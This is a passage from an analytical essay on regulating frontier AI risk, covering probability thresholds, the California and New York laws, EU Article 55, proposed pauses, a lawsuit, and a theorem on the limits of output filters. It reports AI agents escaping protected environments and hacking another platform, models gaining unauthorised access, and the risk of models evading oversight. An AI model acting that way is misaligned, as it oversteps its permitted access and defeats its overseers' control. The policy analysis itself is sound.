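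A developer may also retrain a model, give it new tools or let customers adapt it, and the earlier trials are then evidence about a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results from one environment do not predict reliability in another, and that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. A developer that patches its model after every successful attack may be making the model safer, but it can't count failure-free trials of earlier versions toward its total.

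### Probability and capability thresholds for AI

If testing can't provide a probability of catastrophe, developers must estimate it in some other way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that they eventually define tolerable risk as probability multiplied by severity. Until then, they could set a limit on the probability of a specific scenario. The paper's illustrative limit is a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The choice of number matters a great deal. The limit for an accident that kills 50 people at a British industrial site is 500 times stricter.

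The paper cites aviation as a model because a regulator, rather than companies, chooses the level of risk. It is right that a regulator should choose, but wrong to describe the one-in-a-billion figure as a limit on catastrophic accidents. The figure applies to each type of system failure, and the FAA says it is not a target for the accident rate. A legislature that used the figure for AI would have to decide whether its limit covered one route to disaster, one model or the whole industry.

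*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests building the estimate with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the probabilities of connected events. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a capable group tries to use a model to attack a power grid. If it tries, there is a 10 per cent chance that it defeats the safeguards, and if it does, a 5 per cent chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed. The yearly risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Analysts can revise each figure as evidence arrives, and critics can point to the one they dispute. Where experts cannot agree on a likelihood, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities, which express beliefs as numbers.

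The laboratories mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe dangerous things a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks describing what they will do when a model crosses such a threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all respond by tightening security and controls on deployment.

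OpenAI, for example, defines a "High" threshold as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this approach 0 per cent for stating a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because OpenAI gives a rough figure for the harm but none for its probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

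The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. Developers that sign it must divide each major risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities. They may add probability estimates but do not have to.

Capability thresholds are easier to test than probabilities. If a model completes a dangerous task once, evaluators know it is capable of the task, although a failed attempt may only mean that they prompted it badly. But a capability threshold specifies when a developer should add precautions, not how much risk may remain afterwards. An aviation regulator would leave the same gap if it defined a catastrophic failure without specifying how rare it had to be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes this criticism, saying that AI safety frameworks do not adequately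 answer the question "How safe is safe enough?"

The two methods can work together. A regulator could choose a tolerable probability of mass casualties and then estimate which capabilities would push the risk above it without stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites several recent proposals to make capability thresholds more robust with quantitative tiers and models of particular scenarios. Developers would still test for capabilities, but they would have to explain why they set the thresholds where they did.

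### Guesses and gaming

Critics of numerical limits say that the estimates are guesses, and the regulators partly agree. HSE called its own figures "unavoidably broad estimates". In 1988 it had calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in a million a year, but it could not quantify some kinds of human error. It allowed for them by judging that the true figure was below 1 in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. Nuclear engineers at least had failure records for valves and pumps, but nobody has comparable records for the ways in which an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe.

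Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected engineers think using such probabilities encourages people to delude themselves. They reply that the doubt exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a probability is the natural way to express it. Their answer is persuasive if the developer must also count the chance that its own argument is wrong. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe but admits a 1 per cent chance that it has misunderstood its model, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10. The overall risk is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900, which is 11 times the developer's first estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance of a misunderstanding, so a law that required only the first estimate would leave most of it out.

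A firm can also meet a numerical limit by changing what it counts. HSE declined to set a limit on the average risk to a plant's workers because the average depends on whether the firm includes temporary and contract staff. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by the British safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses such targets.

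How a failure is classified can matter as much as the risk calculation. Boeing classed an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The ban on single faults that could cause a catastrophe therefore did not apply, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On instructions from Congress, the FAA now puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots are likely to respond.

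AI developers have a similar opportunity when they measure marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers use different baselines. If each developer compares its model with the riskiest one already on the market, every release can appear to add little risk. Five releases that each add 20 per cent to the risk of the one before would multiply the original risk by about two and a half.

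These problems are a reason to restrict how firms use a number, but they do not show that the word "safe" would work better, since a firm can interpret a vague word even more freely. Aviation regulators make gaming harder by setting the risk levels themselves, requiring manufacturers to justify their assumptions, and prohibiting designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. A frontier AI developer that sets its own limit, chooses its own baseline and estimates its own risk faces none of these restraints unless the law imposes them.

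## The view that law should require plans and disclosure

Because no regulator can measure a model's chance of causing a disaster, some lawmakers have written duties about things an official can find out, such as whether the developer tested the model, who ran the tests and what managers did with the results. These duties require a developer to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and report serious incidents. Officials can check most of this before any harm occurs.

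A developer can always comply with a duty to publish a document by a set date, even though it cannot be sure that no terrorist will ever get useful advice from its model. Fuller's and Gardner's objections to absolute duties therefore mostly do not apply here, and a legislature can fairly fine a developer for missing the deadline without asking whether it was careless.

Another argument is that legislators still lack evidence about which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, they may lock in ineffective rules, and if they wait, people may be exposed to serious harm. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, the report favours letting them design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving officials the power to verify it. Legislators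 can then use that evidence to write better rules.

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law contained a substantive safety standard, which its drafters weakened several times before the state abandoned it.

### From excluding danger to taking care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. He had already rejected automatic liability for damage, a licence requirement and a right for any member of the public to sue. The bill was meant to prevent what later drafts called "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. By June it covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

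An early version of the bill required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, this meant the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A later version replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption", available if the developer could "provide reasonable assurance" of much the same thing. Under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

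Both versions required the developer to show that something was absent. Under the later one, a model counted as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. The developer therefore had to predict, before training, what those experts might eventually do with the model.

In June 2024 a committee of the state assembly removed the exemption. Its replacement, shown in the marked-up text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), required a developer to have a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". This was arguably the most important change in the bill's history, although it attracted less attention than the later change from "assurance" to "care". A model with enough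 knowledge of virology to help a weapon-maker had failed the old test, but could pass the new one if the developer's safeguards kept the risk reasonable.

The legislature passed the bill in August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), refers to the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses such a risk. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the sponsors' reason for the change was that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, whereas courts already know how to apply reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases.

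A developer can behave carefully and still be unable to show enough to give reasonable assurance. Suppose it runs every test that a careful firm would run, and the results are ambiguous. Its testers got the model to produce partial instructions for a nerve agent, and chemists disagree about whether the instructions would work. The developer cannot give reasonable assurance about the risk. Under the August wording, a court would ask what a careful developer would do next, which might include holding the model back.

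The final bill also kept a separate rule that barred a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The June wording, "can cause or enable", would have been easier for a prosecutor to satisfy.

Changes to enforcement probably weakened the bill more than the change from assurance to care did. The August amendments let the attorney general seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic had asked for such a change, and argues that it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. That seems right, because the main attraction of regulating conduct is that officials can act when a developer skips a test, before anything goes wrong, and the amendment largely removed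 that ability.

### Did the bill demand proof of safety?

Opponents argued that developers could not comply. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, claimed the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" (*Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*). *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to readers of an AI education site, called avoiding liability for users' harmful acts "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure". Researchers at Caltech called the required confidence "virtually impossible".

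Brookings agreed that nobody could prove every possible use of a model safe, but said the bill had never required this. When the Caltech letter came out, the bill still defined "reasonable assurance" as less than full or practical certainty. Brookings thought the misunderstanding had probably contributed to the phrase's removal, which left a less rigorous but more predictable standard.

Brookings makes the stronger argument. The coalition letter was also wrong about the exemption, which was optional. A developer that could not give the assurance could still train its model, but it had to follow the bill's other requirements, including a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down.

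A fairer criticism was that nobody knew what evidence would count as reasonable assurance. Democrats on the U.S. House science committee called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said its standards and evaluations were still badly underdeveloped (House Science Committee Democrats). Even a standard that doesn't require certainty can be unusable if engineers can't tell when they have met it. British employers had a similar difficulty with new technology, but they could borrow good practice from older machines.

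Critics continued to object that the bill demanded the impossible after its standard had changed to reasonable care. The trade association NetChoice organised a letter urging a veto. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) repeated a warning by eight members of Congress that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". That objection applied even less to the reasonable care standard than to the earlier wording. Legislators who soften a duty mainly to satisfy people who call it impossible may give up some protection without gaining many supporters.

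Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 because of which models and uses it covered, not because he thought it demanded the impossible. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved as dangerous. He also objected that it applied stringent standards to basic uses of a large model without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

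### California and New York choose disclosure

Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Their report recommended the "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener based a new bill on it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

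California's *SB 53* places its strongest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how they approach matters such as national standards, thresholds for catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

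The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework must cover risks from models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The company must explain its precautions and why it believes they are adequate. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

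Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. It also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The law contains no general duty to be careful and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The legislature did say in its findings that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*), but it did not make this an obligation.

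New York at first went further. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The original Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required an annual independent audit.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under the heading "strict liability". The label is partly right. The ban concerned the risk from the model, so a developer that had assessed that risk carefully but wrongly might still have broken the law. But the word "unreasonable" left room to argue about how large the risk was and what benefits came with it. If judges had considered only what the developer could have known at the time, the ban would have worked much like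 ordinary negligence law.

No judge will now decide that point, because the amendment Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban. It also removed the audit and replaced the required safety protocol with a framework copied from California's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendment also removed the Act's protection for whistleblowers, although California's law has one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the amendment with the original.

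In other ways New York's law is stricter than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers may not operate in the state without filing a statement of who owns them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make regulations, including additional reporting and publication requirements, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is less clear that the office could use this power to require better safeguards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

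### Europe's duty to mitigate

The European Union kept a substantive duty but did not specify its extent. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must also report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

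Article 55 requires a developer to mitigate risk, which means making it less severe, not eliminating it. But the article doesn't specify when the developer may stop. British law sets that limit at what is reasonably practicable, and American nuclear law sets it at adequate protection. Read literally, the European duty could mean that one small improvement is enough, or that the developer must continue as long as another improvement is possible.

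The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, explain why the criteria are appropriate, and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. They must then compare the model with the criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it.

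This is stronger than SB 53 because a company that follows the Code must reach a decision and act on it. But the company also writes the test it must pass. A cautious developer might treat a model as unacceptable once it gives a biology student useful help with a dangerous virus, while a bolder one might wait until the model can guide a complete beginner through the whole process. Both could comply if they justified their choices well enough to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

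The AI Office's power to question that justification is therefore the main protection against lax criteria. The Office has more leverage than its American counterparts because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with Article 55.

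### A weak plan, faithfully followed

One objection to this approach is that a developer can comply with the law by publishing a poor plan and following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises this objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group preferred the original RAISE Act, which would have required reasonable safeguards and given the state a remedy against companies that failed to protect the public. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to raise minimum standards as industry practice improved.

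Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The scores are weak evidence that the law will fail, because they measure how well its text matches those principles, not how it affects companies. But the analysis addresses the right question, which is whether disclosure is an adequate response to a catastrophic risk.

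Penalizing companies for breaking their own plans can encourage them to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for at least 14 days before release, and another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both then test a new model for ten days, only the first has broken its plan and can be fined, although its promise was the more careful one. A lawyer would suggest that the first company remove the 14-day minimum from next year's framework.

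SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring a developer to state its safety requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. How much detail SB 53 requires is still unsettled, and Ziosi and colleagues list it among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour. For the cheapest model it covered, that maximum would have been at least $10 million.

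Defenders of disclosure reply that a company must publish even a weak plan, so customers, journalists and rivals can see it. The company may not lie to make the plan look stronger, and in California its employees have legal protection if they report a catastrophic risk. Defenders also argue that published plans may raise the standard of care in ordinary negligence law, which already applies to AI developers. If four companies test their models for help with biological weapons and a fifth does not, a victim's lawyer can show a jury the other four plans. Over time, the plans could partly serve as a benchmark for judging a company's precautions, as relevant good practice does for British inspectors.

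These are good reasons to think disclosure is better than nothing. But publicity works only if readers can tell a good plan from a bad one, and companies may redact their plans to protect trade secrets or security. A negligence claim comes only after the injury, and a developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay.

The more ambitious reply is that disclosure gives legislators the evidence for stricter laws. The first year of SB 53 gives that claim mixed support. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that were once hypothetical are now documented. Yet it is unclear whether any incident that year met the threshold for a mandatory report, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE)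 Act* (2026). Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about models escaping control.

The definitions partly explain this. In New York's law, which closely follows California's here, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A legislature would want to learn from such near misses, and the drafters could have included them without demanding anything impossible.

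Requiring an audit would not necessarily fix a weak plan either. The audits in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act checked compliance, and the developer hired the auditor. An honest auditor could confirm that a company had carried out every step of an inadequate plan. To judge the plan itself, the auditor would need a standard. British law has one for risk assessments, which must be "suitable and sufficient", so an inspector can reject a bad assessment even if the employer followed it perfectly. Those words are vague, but an inspector can enforce them. Interest in auditing is growing regardless. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

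### The return to substance in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal bill that would go beyond disclosure and create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a summary of a Reuters report (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

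As described, the duty is an obligation of conduct, so a disaster would not by itself prove a breach. But "with the goal of" could be a weaker standard than reasonable care, since a company can sincerely pursue a goal and do it badly. The wording matters more because the bill would override state AI laws. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have. In early December, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise.

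California moved first when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had rewritten SB 1047, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it, and to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would also extend the definition of a critical safety incident to the kind of loss-of-control incident that SB 53 may have missed. Other legislators introduced separate bills to slow or halt AI development.

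In *RTFB*, a commentary supporting the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the bill would also lower the computing threshold tenfold, to the 10²⁵ operations that the EU uses. It would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general is a co-sponsor, and some OpenAI employees have said they support the bill. It is not yet law, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

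The biggest change would be to verification, with the state assigning "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Because the developer would not choose them, they would have less reason to please it than a hired auditor would. They could also see things a company leaves out of its published framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one.

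However, an evaluator may well find a serious danger before any incident, and the developer may accept the finding and still want to release the model. The state would then need a rule about how much risk is too much, and a duty to assess risk does not by itself provide one.

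## The view that nothing should be released until it is proved safe, and how much can be proved

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, legislators and litigants pushed for versions of a rule that no developer could release a model, or perhaps even build one, until somebody had shown that it was safe. With such a rule, California's embedded evaluators would know what to do about a danger they had found. Supporters of the rule mostly accept that nobody can yet guarantee the safety of a very powerful AI system. They see that as a reason to wait, whereas critics of SB 1047 saw it as a reason to lower the standard.

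### The case for waiting

Regulators have mostly learned about safety from accidents. Inspectors found out how to guard grinding wheels after the wheels had injured people, and aviation regulators can check their one-in-a-billion figure against decades of flying. This works only if people survive each mistake and can correct it. If a developer lost control of a system that could copy itself and outwit anyone trying to shut it down, the mistake might be impossible to correct.

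Making the developer pay for harm afterwards would not work either. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed against the largest AI developers, cites a warning that Anthropic gave investors that November. The company said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This is a serious problem for Weil's strict liability scheme, which relied on compulsory insurance.

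The usual complaint about impossible duties is also weaker here, because a developer can always obey a ban on unproven systems by not releasing one, just as the factory owner can switch off her machine. Gardner was more willing to accept strict rules where people can choose not to take part in the activity, and nobody has to build a superhuman AI. The German judges in *Kalkar* accepted that a licence could be refused because a safeguard was missing.

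The argument is about who should lose when the evidence is unclear. People get the benefits of a safe system late if officials wrongly delay it, but they may lose everything if officials wrongly allow a dangerous one. Suppose that releasing a system now carries a 2 per cent chance of irreversible disaster, that a year of safety research would cut the chance to 1 per cent, and that the delay would cost £500 billion in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than £50 trillion of harm, because 1 per cent of £50 trillion is £500 billion. A disaster that killed most people would do far more harm than that.

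The example depends on the research succeeding. If the risk were still 2 per cent after a year, the delay would have postponed the danger without reducing it. Meanwhile, some patients would have died waiting for medicines the system could have helped discover, and a less careful developer in another country might have released a similar system. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when somebody can say what evidence would end the wait and how researchers might produce it.

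### What would end a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

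That condition is scientific consensus, which differs from proof. A proof shows that a precisely stated property follows from stated assumptions, and anyone with the training can check it. Scientists can agree that something is safe without proving it, as they do about common vaccines, and their agreement can be mistaken. Consensus is hard to use as a legal test because a statute would have to specify whose opinion counts and how many dissenters are too many. Many leading experts on frontier AI work for the companies that want to build it.

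Under regulatory approval, a named official examines the evidence, applies a legal standard and makes a decision that a court can review. This requires neither proof nor agreement. The American nuclear regulator licenses power stations this way, on a finding of "adequate protection". Approval gives a developer a clear way to end the wait, but it is only as strict as the standard the official applies. Outside review is weaker than approval if the reviewer has no power to refuse. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or penalty.

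According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would create criminal penalties and prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government had safeguards in place. Congress could meet that condition by adopting safeguards that nobody had shown to work. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Banning superintelligence permanently is at least candid, because it does not offer developers a test they might never be able to pass.

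California legislators introduced two more proposals on 7 December 2026. SB 11, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium, appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's bill for a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as also covering human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The condition for ending a temporary pause matters as much as its scope. A pause with a fixed end date gives researchers time but ends whatever they find. If an official must first make a finding about safety, the wording of that finding becomes the real safety standard.

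SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would slow development without stopping it. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety research and other work, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could act if progress accelerated fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), it could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, require spending on safety and delay a company's internal use of new models.

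Under this bill, developers could carry on until the state found a danger. A ban would make them stop until somebody found that it was safe to continue, so ambiguous evidence would keep them stopped under a ban but not under the bill.

The bill would also cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to self-improvement, with quarterly adjustments, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A cap on the share is easy to state but may not slow a company that is growing quickly. Under a 20 per cent cap, for example, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for this research, or 400,000 if it bought another million. Regulators would need the bill's other powers to stop that growth. By Mowshowitz's account, those powers could include absolute limits on capability.

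Mowshowitz supports SB 27, although he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have worried that officials might implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, gave a different reason. Adler said that companies are neglecting basic safety practices because none of them will risk falling behind. If Adler is right, a rule that slows all the leading companies could improve safety even if nobody learns how to prove that a system is safe.

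### Asking a judge to stop the industry

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had already filed suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Their complaint opens with an incident that July, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from supposedly protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The plaintiffs argue that developers know they cannot reliably control their systems.

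Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful in their complaint: recursive self-improvement, developing human-level or superhuman AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work, which may help them show they have a right to sue.

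According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order barring each developer from building or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day they filed. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control. The first request limits capability rather than danger, so a developer could break the order by releasing a safer but more capable model, yet obey it while selling models that, according to the complaint, already break the law. The judge would also have to decide whether a new model that was better at mathematics but worse at biology counted as more capable.

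The request goes well beyond *TVA v Hill*, in which the judges stopped one dam under a specific command from Congress. The nonprofits rely on general words about unfairness and nuisance, so a judge who granted the order would be making most of the rule herself. No judge had ruled on the case by mid-November.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a condition that a developer could satisfy more easily than proof of safety. Bot Mutiny, relaying a Reuters report, says that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the filing and promised not to resume until it had added safeguards. Another lawsuit accuses several developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. Companies may therefore face a collusion claim if they agree to wait and a request for an injunction if they race. That is a good argument for a statute, because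 a legislature, unlike a company, can order every developer to wait.

### A theorem about perfect filters

Developers commonly place a filter between a model and its users to block dangerous outputs. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when such a filter can be perfect, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything.

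The result depends on whether the rule about forbidden outputs is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any output and in finite time, whether the rule forbids it. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable because a computer can search the text for each phrase and stop at the end.

Some precise rules are not decidable. The classic example comes from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose somebody had written a checker that could always tell whether a program would finish or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that ran the checker on its own code and did the opposite of the result, running forever if the result was "finishes" and finishing if it was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

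A filter for harmful programs runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a programmer takes any program, confines it so that it can do no damage, and adds an instruction to delete a hospital's records as soon as it finishes. The combined program deletes the records only if the original program finishes. A filter that could always recognise harmful programs by reading them would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

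Amer and colleagues then prove that, if a model can output any finite string of text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. One direction is simple, because an algorithm that decides which outputs the rule forbids can serve as the filter.

For the other direction, suppose a developer has a perfect filter and someone wants to know whether the rule forbids a particular text. The filter looks at both the prompt and the output, and it only has to be right about outputs the model could actually give to that prompt. So the person first needs a prompt that can produce the text. She works through every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces the text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. She then gives the filter that prompt and the text, and takes its answer. This procedure always ends with the right answer, so the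 rule is decidable. Therefore, if the rule is undecidable, no perfect filter exists.

Every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes, however well it is engineered. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them, and the result would be a perfect filter, which cannot exist for such a rule. A filter that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a second language model as the filter or adding random choices does not change this.

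The mathematics builds on results by Turing, Kurt Gödel and Henry Rice, and Amer and colleagues say that several of their results are close to known ones. Their contribution is to state the assumptions precisely, which makes it easier to see when a claim that safety is "mathematically impossible" goes too far.

### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop after a certain length, so they can produce only a finite number of different outputs. In principle, a filter could hold a complete list of the forbidden ones, so the theorem does not apply and a perfect filter exists. But knowing that it exists is not the same as knowing how to build it. A model that chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 could produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers that are 1,000 fragments long, far too many to list. There may be a shorter method for a particular rule, but someone would have to find it.

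The theorem also gives no minimum error rate. A filter can make infinitely many mistakes on texts that hardly ever appear and still be right almost every time. Imagine a list covering 99.9 per cent of what a model is likely to say in ordinary use, with every item correctly marked as permitted or forbidden. Marking the list would be the hard part, but a filter that passed only the items marked as permitted would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than once in 1,000 uses.

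A low average error rate is little comfort when someone is attacking the system. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss per use:

*probability that the user is an attacker* × *probability that the attack succeeds* × *minimum loss from a success*

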